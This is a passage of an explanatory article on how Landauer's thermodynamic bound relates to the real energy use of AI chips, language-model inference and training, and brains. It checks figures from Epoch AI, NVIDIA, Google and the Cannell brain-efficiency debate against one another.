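Perfecting the arithmetic without improving the memory would save less than 2% of the energy for a single user and about 8% for the batch of 64. The arithmetic-only ceiling is 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, but this machine would reach only 1.5 × 10¹⁰ with one user and 8 × 10¹⁰ with 64. Though still a valid upper limit for machines that erase 16 bits per FLOP, the ceiling is a poor forecast unless the forecaster also expects memory access to become hundreds of millions of times more efficient. The same applies to Forethought's 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, which is also based only on the bits that arithmetic erases.

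Counting kT ln 2 for every bit read causes the opposite error. The weights don't change while the model answers questions, so a machine could read them any number of times without erasing anything. Counting those reads would add 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules to each token's minimum, but the bound adds nothing for them. The cache has to be cleared when the conversation ends, and the minimum energy for erasing all 26 gigabytes is at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. If the model wrote the whole text itself, it read each cache entry about 5,000 times on average, so counting every read would overstate that minimum by the same factor. A reversible machine could avoid even the final erasure by running its computation backwards.

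Training overwrites the weights once per update. The minimum energy for overwriting 65 billion 16-bit weights is at most 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules, and the true minimum is lower because a small update leaves each new value close to the old one. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, so an update that uses four million tokens takes 24 million FLOP per weight. If each FLOP erases 16 bits, the minimum energy for the arithmetic is 24 million times the 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules for the weights. Overwriting weights therefore matters only for a machine that erases almost nothing during arithmetic.

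### A neural network made of springs

Tkachenko analyses such a machine. It represents each number in the network by a physical coordinate, such as a position, and ties each layer to the one before it with springs. The springs are relaxed only when every coordinate has the value the network's equations require. To run the network, an operator sets the input coordinates and lets the rest settle.

The first of two bounds covers very slow operation. Each input has exactly one relaxed state, which moves smoothly as the input changes. The system's free energy determines how much work a slow change requires, and it is the same for every input and every set of weights, so slow inference needs no work. Landauer's bound doesn't apply, because this machine has no pairs of long-lived states to merge.

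The second bound covers operation at finite speed, where friction matters:

work ≥ D² / (μτ).

Here D is the distance between the old and new thermal states (technically the Wasserstein-2 distance), μ measures how easily the coordinates move, and τ is the time allowed. Doubling the time halves the minimum work, as with adiabatic charging. At the fastest speed that still gives reliable answers, the bound is about kT for each number in the network's widest layer. The number of multiplications doesn't affect the bound, because the springs do the multiplications as they settle.

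Tkachenko tested the bounds by simulating a small network that reads handwritten digits. In slow runs, the work came within 4% of the second bound. Very fast runs also took little work, but only because the network hadn't finished settling, and its answers were no better than chance.

Learning does require some energy, however slowly it runs. Thermal motion jostles the weights, so training has to lower the network's average energy by at least about kT per weight for the learned values to stand out from that motion. Different training examples also pull the weights in different directions, and the wasted motion turns into heat. The total is a few kT per weight for all of training. For 671 billion weights, one kT per weight is 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ joules.

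| Tkachenko's estimates (joules per token) | Present hardware | Digital, 16 bits erased per FLOP | Springs, very slow | Springs, fastest useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 65 billion weights | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Training, 671 billion weights | 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹⁴ |

The figures of 10⁻¹⁴ joules assume about a million coordinates. That seems too many for the widest layer of a model this size, which usually has tens of thousands. It looks more like the total across all layers. With 30,000 coordinates, the formula gives about 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

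Tkachenko concludes that memory, rather than arithmetic, determines the thermodynamic energy requirement of a neural network. This is a good reason to reject kT ln 2 per operation as a limit on all neural networks. But "memory" here means acquiring the weights during training, which is unrelated to the 55 joules for reading a terabyte. The analysis leaves out the energy needed to write, hold and reset the weights once the network has learned them, as well as the energy for control, measurement and data conversion. It also doesn't cover attention or normalisation, two standard parts of a language model. The energy it derives for learning applies to weights that settle passively under the influence of the training examples, so it isn't a minimum for every way of obtaining weights. A digital machine, for example, can copy a trained model into blank memory using negligible energy.

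### When forgetting saves energy

Physicists at the University of Innsbruck have studied what a system should remember if it wants to use as little energy as possible. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, consider an agent that repeatedly receives a symbol from its environment and replaces it with a symbol of its own, its action. The agent can gain energy from this exchange. If it receives a predictable symbol and sends back a random one, it can turn heat from the surroundings into work, which is erasure in reverse. Its average gain per round, in units of kT ln 2, is at most

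H(action | memory) − H(incoming symbol | memory),

where H(X | memory) is the entropy of X that remains once the agent has consulted its memory.

If the actions don't affect what comes next, the best agent predicts as well as it can, because prediction lowers the second term. If the actions do affect what comes next, remembering past ones may improve the predictions, but it also lowers the first term, because an action the agent has on record isn't random to the agent, and the agent gains nothing from having sent it.

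Fiderer and colleagues analyzed an environment that always returns 0 after action 0, and returns 0 or 1 with equal probability after action 1. An agent with no memory does best by choosing action 0 about 71% of the time. Its actions then have 0.87 bits of entropy and the incoming symbols 0.60, so it gains 0.27 kT ln 2 per round. If the agent remembers each action, it predicts better, and the entropy of the incoming symbol given its memory falls to 0.29 bits. But the entropy of its action given its memory falls to zero, so it now loses 0.29 kT ln 2 per round. They proved that in this environment no agent of any finite memory size can be both as predictive and as energy-efficient as possible.

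The headline of the university's press release, idw's *The price of remembering* (2026), says that AI "must learn to forget" to be as energy-efficient as possible. Its example is a robot that would predict a door's movement better if it remembered how hard it had pushed. The theorem shows only that such environments exist, and it assumes ideal, slow operation at a constant temperature. The paper calls the relevance to AI speculative. The gain in the example is 8 × 10⁻²² joules per round, and reading one bit from an H200's memory takes about nine billion times as much energy.

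## How far today's chips are from the bound

AI hardware uses from about 18 million to 250 million times kT ln 2 per FLOP, while a single logic gate uses as little as 35,000 times kT ln 2 each time it switches. Writers quote all of these figures as the distance to Landauer's bound. It is a mistake to apply the gap measured for a gate, a FLOP or a whole accelerator (a processor built for AI) to either of the others.

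### One gate, one FLOP, one accelerator

Epoch AI collected typical energy figures for 2023 chips. Switching one CMOS gate took between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, and the arithmetic for one 16-bit FLOP took about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip at the time, drew 700 watts and had a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so each FLOP took about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

| What is measured | Energy (joules) | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
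|---|---|---|
| One gate switching, low estimate | 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁴ |
| One gate switching, high estimate | 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁷ |
| One 16-bit FLOP, arithmetic only | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| One 16-bit FLOP, whole H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.5 × 10⁸ |

The high estimate of 10⁻¹³ joules per gate can't apply to the arithmetic circuits of a modern chip. A 16-bit multiplication takes hundreds of gates, which at that rate would together use far more than 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

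A gate erases roughly one bit, so it is sensible to compare its energy use with kT ln 2. A FLOP erases many more bits, and its gap from kT ln 2 is larger mostly because it uses many gates. Dividing 5 × 10⁷ by the 671 gates of a 16-bit floating-point multiplier gives about 78,000, which is close to the low estimate for one gate. The whole chip uses nearly five times as much energy as the arithmetic alone because the 700 watts also power the memory, the control circuits and the wires between them.

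### The newest accelerators

NVIDIA's newest AI chip is the Rubin GPU. Its June 2026 datasheet lists a peak of 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for dense arithmetic in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format, and 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for sparse arithmetic. Sparse ratings usually count multiplications that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero, so the dense figure is the one to compare with a physical limit.

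The datasheet doesn't list the chip's power rating, but its performance comparisons assume 1,800 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* says the rating later rose to 2,300 watts. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* lists about 24 kilowatts for a system with eight GPUs, and NVIDIA's documentation lists 227 kilowatts for a rack of 72 at the highest power setting.

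| Hardware | Power | Arithmetic | FLOP/J | kT ln 2 per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 1.8 kW | 4-bit, sparse | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10⁷ |
| Rubin GPU | 1.8 kW | 4-bit, dense | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Rubin GPU | 2.3 kW | 4-bit, dense | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10⁷ |
| Rubin GPU | 1.8 kW | 8-bit, dense | 9.7 × 10¹² | 3.6 × 10⁷ |
| Rubin GPU | 1.8 kW | 16-bit, dense | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
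| Eight-GPU system | 24 kW | 4-bit, dense | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10⁷ |
| 72-GPU rack | 227 kW | 4-bit, dense | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 3.1 × 10⁷ |
| 40,000-GPU site | 100 MW | 4-bit, dense | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10⁷ |

A fair round figure for 4-bit arithmetic in 2026 is 10¹³ FLOP/J, which means each FLOP uses 3.5 × 10⁷ times kT ln 2. That efficiency is about five times too high for 16-bit arithmetic on the same chip.

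The last row makes the site look more efficient than the racks inside it, when it should be less efficient. NVIDIA's figure for the site, 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, is the peak of one GPU multiplied by 40,000. That many GPUs fill about 556 racks, which would need 126 megawatts at 227 kilowatts each. The design fits them into 100 megawatts by shifting power between racks, assuming they don't all need the maximum at once. The site therefore can't run every chip at its peak, and its true throughput is lower than NVIDIA's figure.

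Google's newest chips are the TPU 8t, for training, and the TPU 8i, for running trained models. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives 4-bit peaks of 1.26 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the 8t and 1.01 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the 8i, without specifying dense or sparse. It doesn't give the chips' power, so nobody can calculate FLOP/J from Google's figures. A TPU 8t would have to run on 650 to 830 watts to match Rubin's FLOP/J. Google claims up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, but the post doesn't state the precision used in the comparison. The TPU 8t is Google's first training chip with native 4-bit arithmetic, which by itself doubles the throughput of the matrix unit.

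All of these are peak rates, and memory access can keep real workloads far below them.

### A ceiling for present technology

CMOS has limits of its own, well above Landauer's bound. Epoch AI estimated them with a model that adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires. For each 4-bit FLOP,

E = N × Q + N × C × L × V²,

where N is the number of transistors that switch, Q is the energy lost in each switch, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the length of wire charged per switch, and V is the voltage. The second term is the usual CV² loss.

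| Input | Range | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switches per FLOP, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance of wire, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

Each middle value here is the geometric mean of the top and bottom of its range, so the ratio of top to middle equals the ratio of middle to bottom.

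For the energy per switch, Epoch AI starts from a barrier energy of kT ln 2 and multiplies it by 10 to 100 to make the transistor reliable. The paper gives kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but that is the value of kT. This error of a factor of 1.4 hardly affects the result, because the model uses a range based on earlier studies that spans a factor of 33.

The bottom of that range looks too low for ordinary logic. An energy of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules is about 7 kT, and if noise makes a switch fail with probability e^(−E/kT), one switch in 1,400 would fail. A chip that makes 3 × 10¹⁶ switches a second needs about 46 kT, or 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, to limit errors to one an hour. The middle of the range is 42 kT, so the model's central case already has transistors operating near the lowest energy at which they would be reliable.

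The number of switches comes from a 4-bit integer multiplier with 16 AND gates, eight full adders and four half adders. These use 6, 28 and 12 transistors each, respectively, for a total of 368. Epoch AI rounds this down to 300 because designing the circuit as a whole can save a few transistors. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle, which gives the minimum of 30.

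The maximum of 3,000 allows for control circuits and other overhead. Epoch AI checked this against the H100, which has 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 GHz. Multiplying these two numbers and dividing by the chip's FLOP/s gives 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit FLOP per cycle. Even if only a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is about ten times the 4,800 that a 16-bit multiplier should need.

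Wires are harder to improve than transistors. Their capacitance has stayed near 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre in every industry roadmap from 2007 to 2022. Making wires thinner raises their resistance faster than it lowers their capacitance, which slows the signal. Better insulation could cut capacitance by a factor of four at most, and the materials tend to be too brittle to survive manufacturing. Spacing the wires out makes the chip bigger, so signals have further to travel, and even light covers only 16 centimetres per cycle at the H100's clock speed. The model still allows a tenfold improvement.

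Shorter wires need smaller transistors. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire per switch, five times the 48-nanometre spacing between transistor gates in the most advanced processes. It assumes that this ratio stays fixed as the spacing shrinks to somewhere between 38 nanometres, an industry projection for 2037, and 2.5 nanometres, close to the size of a few atoms.

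Lowering the voltage would save the most energy, because energy use depends on the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory transistors can still switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage they carry only four times as much current when on as when off, and complex logic becomes very hard to keep free of errors. In studies of real circuits, energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because circuits run more slowly at lower voltages and so leak for longer. The model leaves out leakage because modern transistors leak very little. This simplification is reasonable at today's voltages but less safe near 0.1 volts, and Epoch AI lists it as something to improve.

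With every input at its middle value, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP and the wires 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the ceiling is 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each input at random from its range, with an equal chance of landing in each factor of ten. The simulation also varied how strongly the inputs were correlated, since the true correlation is unknown. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. This is about half the figure from the middle values because the larger of the two energies in each draw dominates the sum.

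The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so roughly two thirds of the results should lie between 10¹⁵ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶. This spread reflects the ranges Epoch AI chose and isn't a measured uncertainty.

The paper's summary table wrongly gives the ceiling from wires alone as 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J. The listed inputs give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The simulation can't have used the printed range, because the geometric mean of that range is 4.4 × 10¹⁵, already below the published result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, and adding the transistors could only have lowered it further.

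Conventional chips could stop improving at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, where each FLOP still uses about 74,000 times kT ln 2. This practical ceiling matters far more than Landauer's bound for a forecast of CMOS hardware. A factor of 300 in the gap comes from the number of switches, and a factor of 60 comes from the energy that makes each switch reliable. Wires double the total, and uncertainty in the inputs roughly doubles it again.

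The model's estimate may still be too generous, because it treats the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical and leaves out the long wires to memory. It also relies on large improvements that the industry doesn't expect soon. Under the roadmap's projections for 2037 (0.6 volts, 38-nanometre spacing and no change in capacitance), 300 wires use 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per FLOP. This wire energy alone limits the chip to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, only about 12 times Rubin's efficiency.

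Epoch AI's model excludes reversible circuits, analog and optical computing, carbon nanotube wires, and designs that compute inside the memory, so the ceiling could also be too low for such hardware.

### How much of the room newer chips have used

Epoch AI converts its ceiling to 16-bit arithmetic by dividing by 16, because multiplication takes work proportional to the square of the precision. This gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, about 207 times better than the H100. In its summary, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency could improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

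Rubin has closed little of the gap between the H100 and the bound. Its 16-bit arithmetic is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100's if Rubin draws 1,800 watts, and 1.2 times if it draws 2,300. Comparing Rubin's headline 4-bit figure with the H100's 16-bit figure gives a 14-fold improvement, but most of that comes from using shorter numbers, which also raises the ceiling 16-fold.

| Dense arithmetic | H100 (FLOP/J) | Rubin (FLOP/J) | CMOS ceiling (FLOP/J) | Room left above Rubin |
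|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130 to 170 times |
| 8-bit | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7.6 to 9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 to 150 times |
| 4-bit | not supported | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240 to 310 times |

The 8-bit row is probably the fairest comparison, since both chips support that format and AI developers use it heavily. It shows roughly a threefold gain. Rubin has more room left at 4 bits than at 16 because going from 16 bits to 4 makes it only about nine times as efficient, while the model predicts 16 times. This is presumably because memory and control circuits don't shrink with the square of the precision.

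Chip buyers have had limited reason to demand chips closer to the efficiency ceiling. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and Epoch AI estimates that five years of electricity for it would cost around $3,000. At those prices it makes sense to run a chip fast, even if a slower one would do more FLOP per joule.

### Extrapolating to the bound

Forecasts of when computers will reach Landauer's bound usually extend a past trend in energy efficiency. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* assumed that efficiency would double every 1.57 years, the average from 1946 to 2009. It concluded in 2016 that processors would reach the bound in less than 18 years if every transistor discards a bit in each computation, and within 59 years if a 64-bit computation discards only 64 bits.

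Neither date follows from the paper's numbers. Under the first assumption, the gap is a factor of about 40, which closes in eight years at that doubling time, so processors would have reached the bound in 2024. Under the second, the gap is a factor of 2.7 billion, which takes 49 years to close. The published figure of 59 years is correct for a machine that discards a single bit per computation.

The first assumption is also impossible in practice. The paper's four-processor machine performs about 430 computations per clock cycle, so every transistor would have to discard a bit hundreds of times per cycle. If each transistor instead discards one bit per cycle, the gap rises to about 4,300 and the forecast comes back to 19 years, which is close to the published 18 by coincidence.

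| Bits discarded per computation | Gap in 2016 | Years to close, doubling every 1.57 years | Years to close, doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 × 10⁹ (every transistor, every computation) | 40 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 × 10⁷ (every transistor, every clock cycle) | 4,300 | 19 | 33 |
| 64 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 49 | 85 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 59 | 101 |

The last column uses a more recent trend. According to studies Epoch AI cites, efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that, and GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic also doubled in efficiency every 2.7 years over the 15 years to 2023. An average since 1946 hides this slowdown. Using the later rate makes the wait until each date 70% longer.

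Even the recent doubling time depends on the precision of the arithmetic being compared. The H100 came out in 2022, about four years before Rubin. The gain between them implies a doubling time of 6 to 13 years for 16-bit arithmetic and 2 to 3 years for 8-bit arithmetic. Comparing 16-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin gives about one year, but chip designers can't keep reducing precision many more times, because a 4-bit number has few bits left to remove.

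The larger problem with these forecasts is that they assume the trend continues all the way to the bound. If energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, Rubin's successors would reach Epoch AI's central estimate of the CMOS ceiling for 4-bit arithmetic in about 21 years. Reaching one kT ln 2 per FLOP would take 65 years, so the trend would have to continue on some other technology for the last 44. The same problem applies to Forethought's gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude, which would take 58 years to close at that rate.

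### Single devices near the bound

Laboratories have built individual devices that work within a few times kT ln 2, and news of them can give the impression that computers are close to this limit. *"Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics"* (Amir, October 2026) reported on a superconducting memory bit that runs at an estimated five times the limit.

The original paper, *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026), makes more cautious claims. It studies a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current around a thread of magnetic field, in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. Irregularities in the film hold the vortex in place. Where two irregularities lie a few nanometres apart, the vortex can settle at either, like the particle in Landauer's trough.

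They pushed the vortex back and forth with an alternating current and tracked it with a magnetic sensor that can detect movements of less than a nanometre. A vortex that moves in step with the force loses no energy over a cycle. If it has to jump a barrier, it lags behind, and they could calculate the energy lost from the lag, even when the amount was far too small to detect as heat. With a strong, slow drive, one pair of spots needed about four times kT ln 2 per cycle.

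That measurement covers a full cycle, in which the alternating current carries the vortex across and back from a known position. An erasure instead has to start from an unknown position and end in a chosen one. The experiment couldn't measure an erasure directly, so Fridman and colleagues simulated it, using the properties of the same pair of spots. They started the vortex on a random side, tilted the trough once, and averaged 1,000 runs. This simulation gave the figure of five times the bound, at 150,000 operations a second. In fast operation, an erasure takes a quarter of the work of a full cycle, because a full cycle has two crossings and an erasure needs one only half the time.

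In some very slow runs, the measured work fell below kT ln 2. This doesn't contradict Landauer's bound, because the vortex had time to hop between the two spots at random and so wasn't storing a bit. As the current removed the tilt, the vortex reabsorbed the heat it had released.

Random hopping also limits the device's use as a memory. The vortex behind the five-times figure hops about 7,000 times a second with no current applied, so it keeps a bit for around 0.14 milliseconds. The team estimates from simulations that another pair of spots would hold a vortex for about 12 days, but moving that vortex took more energy. Fridman and colleagues project from slower tests that a practical version could run at 250 MHz for about ten times kT ln 2.

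Refrigeration uses additional energy, as noted in Amir's headline. At 4.2 kelvin, five times kT ln 2 is 2 × 10⁻²² joules, about half a million times less than the lowest figure for a CMOS gate. Even with an ideal refrigerator, the total energy is five times the bound at room temperature, which reduces the advantage over CMOS to a factor of 7,000. Real refrigerators use several times more energy than ideal ones.

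A computer made of such devices would still have to write, read and connect them. In Epoch AI's model, a better switch reduces the transistors' energy but not the wires'. Replacing every transistor in the middle case with a device that uses five times kT ln 2 at room temperature cuts the transistors' energy from 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per FLOP. The wires still use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so the whole chip becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even a switch that used no energy would only double the chip's efficiency.

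Superconducting circuits can avoid much of the loss in ordinary wires, but connecting different parts still takes energy. Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, sent bits around a ring of 256 identical superconducting junctions. Each bit was a vortex that moved from one junction to the next. Each shift dissipated less than kT ln 2 at the ring's temperature of 4.2 kelvin, even when the vortices circled the ring up to 1.4 billion times a second. This doesn't violate Landauer's bound, because moving a bit doesn't erase it.

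Tolpygo and colleagues then built a second ring that alternated ordinary sections with sections of nSQUIDs, switchable two-state elements that engineers have proposed for reversible logic. This ring still only moved bits, but each shift now took at least 16 times kT ln 2. The team attributes the increase to energy barriers between the two kinds of section and to the vortices moving unevenly through the ring.

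## Claims that brains and chips are already near the limit

Some writers use Landauer's bound to argue that the human brain, and perhaps the graphics chip, already works with close to the least energy that physics allows, which would leave little room for improvement. They usually go wrong by estimating the energy that ordinary hardware needs and then calling the result a thermodynamic limit.

Jacob Cannell makes a much-debated version of the argument in his essay *Brain Efficiency*. He concludes that the brain probably uses no more than about ten times the minimum energy for a computer of its size. He estimates that graphics chips (GPUs) from 2021 are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own minimum.

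Cannell cares about this because it affects how fast AI could improve after matching the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, had put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limit. If so, Cannell reasons, hardware could still improve about a millionfold after AI matched the brain. That might take two decades at the usual pace. If AI systems sped up the work, it might take far less, resulting in a fast takeoff. If the brain is already near the limit, little room for improvement would remain once AI matched it, and progress should then be slower.

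The argument rests on minimum energies for switching a bit, sending it along a wire and multiplying two numbers. Cannell gives these in electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Landauer's bound at room temperature is 0.018 eV, which both sides round to 0.02. The critics' figures below come from *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by DaemonicSigil.

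| Operation | Cannell's minimum | Critics' minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one bit reliably | up to 1 eV | 0.02 eV |
| Sending one bit along a millimetre of wire | 60,000 to 600,000 eV | none |
| One 8-bit multiplication | about 6,000 eV | less than 0.32 eV |

### How much energy a reliable bit needs

Cannell's argument starts from thermal noise, which flips a bit held in place by a barrier energy E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). When E is kT ln 2, that probability is one half, so Cannell concludes that Landauer's bound describes a useless bit. He puts the error rate at about one in a hundred at 0.1 eV. For high reliability he uses 1 eV, which is 39 kT, or 56 times the bound.

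Landauer's bound comes from a drop in entropy, and kT ln 2 is the minimum heat for erasing a random bit with an operation that always works. It is easy to misread this as the minimum for an "erasure" that leaves the bit wrong half the time. Such an operation doesn't reduce the bit's entropy, so its minimum heat is zero. The expression behind the misreading happens to give the same number as Landauer's bound.

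DaemonicSigil objects that a machine doesn't have to lose the barrier energy, and traces Cannell's formula to a paper by Michael Frank. Frank temporarily assumed that all of a bit's energy turns to heat, but explained later in the same paper that a machine can recover part of that energy.

In Landauer's trough, slowly raising the hump beside a particle at rest takes almost no work, however high the hump goes. But in a CMOS chip, a transistor's barrier depends on charge that the chip has to supply, and only an adiabatic design recovers most of the energy used to supply it.

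Cannell answered that he had also cited Landauer and two other groups, one of which derives a minimum of about 1 eV, and that any conventional irreversible computer loses the whole bit energy. His number is reasonable for such computers. The earlier estimate for a chip that makes one error an hour was 46 kT, or 1.2 eV. But this loss comes from how people build logic circuits, and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't require it.

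### Energy per nanometre of wire

In Cannell's model, a wire is a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron at 1 eV. Each tile dissipates the energy of one bit when it passes the bit to the next tile. That gives about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre. Using weaker signals with heavy error correction lowers this to about 10 femtojoules. Cannell calls this an excellent fit to the measured energy use of wires on chips.

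Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum energy per nanometre. Steven Byrnes explains the error in the tile model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). If the voltage at one end of a 0.1 mm wire rises smoothly over 0.1 nanoseconds, the whole wire rises together, because the signal crosses it in about a picosecond. Neighbouring tiles therefore never hold different bits, and the wire never merges two states into one.

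Byrnes attributes the high energy use of real wires to a voltage mismatch. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Because energy grows with the square of the voltage, the wires use about 500,000 times more energy than they need to.

Byrnes's explanation also accounts for Cannell's good fit. A wire with capacitance C charges or discharges only when the bit changes, which for random data is half the time, so the average loss is ½CV². At 500 millivolts, this is 11 femtojoules per millimetre with the capacitance Byrnes assumes for future chips, and 19 with a value measured on Intel's 14-nanometre process. Ordinary circuit theory therefore predicts the same range as the tile model, so the fit doesn't show which is right.

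At a lower voltage of 0.7 millivolts, the same formula gives 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per millimetre. That is about eight times kT ln 2 for a length that contains a million of Cannell's tiles.

Another participant in the debate, spxtr, tested the model on a real product, a 100-metre coaxial cable. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reprints the calculation. When the cable carries a one-watt signal at 5 GHz, about 0.9 watts turns to heat along the way. The remaining signal can carry 160 billion bits a second, according to Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. The loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 1/200 of the low end of Cannell's range. A weaker signal loses even less energy per bit, because the heat falls in proportion to the power while the capacity falls only slowly. By the same formulas, a one-microwatt signal loses about 1.6 ×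 10⁻²² joules per bit per millimetre, less than a tenth of kT ln 2.

Cannell's later defence draws on the fact that a coaxial cable is far larger than a wire on a chip. In the comments on Byrnes's post, he regretted using the word "fundamental" and instead described a trade-off between size and energy. By his figures, the thinnest nerve fibres use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, and thicker, insulated ones use about 5 × 10⁻²¹, much like copper wires. Evolution and engineers arrived at the same trade-off with very different materials, and he sees this as evidence of a hard limit.

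It may be evidence of a practical limit, but it doesn't justify the tiles. A commenter on the same post traced them to work by Cavin and Zhirnov on the densest possible processor, where each switch has to copy its output to about four others. The energy per tile in that work is the energy needed to get enough electrons to each of the four inputs. For long wires, Cavin and Zhirnov used the same capacitance formula as Byrnes.

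Byrnes doesn't expect chips to close the gap soon. Chips would need switches that respond to a millivolt, or a tiny voltage converter at every transistor. Laboratories have built early versions of some of these, but factories would have to make billions of them at an acceptable price. He also allows that sending a bit cleanly might take up to 20 kT in some circumstances, whatever the distance. This is close to the 17 kT that Freitas and colleagues derived for an abruptly switched channel with an error rate of one in 10¹⁵.

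### Whether multiplication has to be analogue

A synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another, multiplies an incoming signal by the synapse's strength. It represents values in analogue form, as numbers of charged particles. These numbers fluctuate at random, as photon counts do in optical hardware, so distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes about 256², or 65,536, particles. Cannell rounds this to 100,000. At 0.1 eV each, 65,536 particles use 6,600 eV, or about 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

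DaemonicSigil accepts that synapses work this way but points out that computers don't have to. Digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases at most the 16 input bits. At 0.02 eV per bit, that comes to 0.32 eV, about 20,000 times less.

That comparison is thermodynamically fair, but a conventional chip can't get down to 0.32 eV because its gates erase far more than 16 bits during the calculation. An 8-bit Braun multiplier has about 1,950 transistors. If each switches once at Cannell's 1 eV, the multiplication takes about 2,000 eV, not counting the wires. So on Cannell's assumptions, the energies of the analogue and digital versions are within a factor of about three of each other. That agrees with his remark that digital multipliers start to do better at around 8 bits.

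The choice of 8 bits matters more. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse at around 5 bits. That is 32 levels, so about 1,000 particles would be enough, and the minimum energy falls by a factor of 64. He defends 8 bits by arguing that precision varies between synapses and the most precise ones dominate the total, and that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn. Both points are plausible, but neither establishes the average.

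Yudkowsky questioned the same step on biological grounds in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). He noted that each signal across a synapse takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, and that thousands of ions flow through the cell membrane and have to be pumped back. Since each of those movements is irreversible, he asked how such a system could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. Cannell replied that the synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and that an analogue device needs many particles to do this precisely.

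Cannell's answer explains why a synapse would use thousands of particles, but it explains less well why one would use 100,000, the number of ions he says cross the membrane in a typical transmission. If a typical synapse has 5 bits of precision, his formula requires only a hundredth of that number, and using 100,000 ions starts to look wasteful.

### Adding up the brain and the graphics chip

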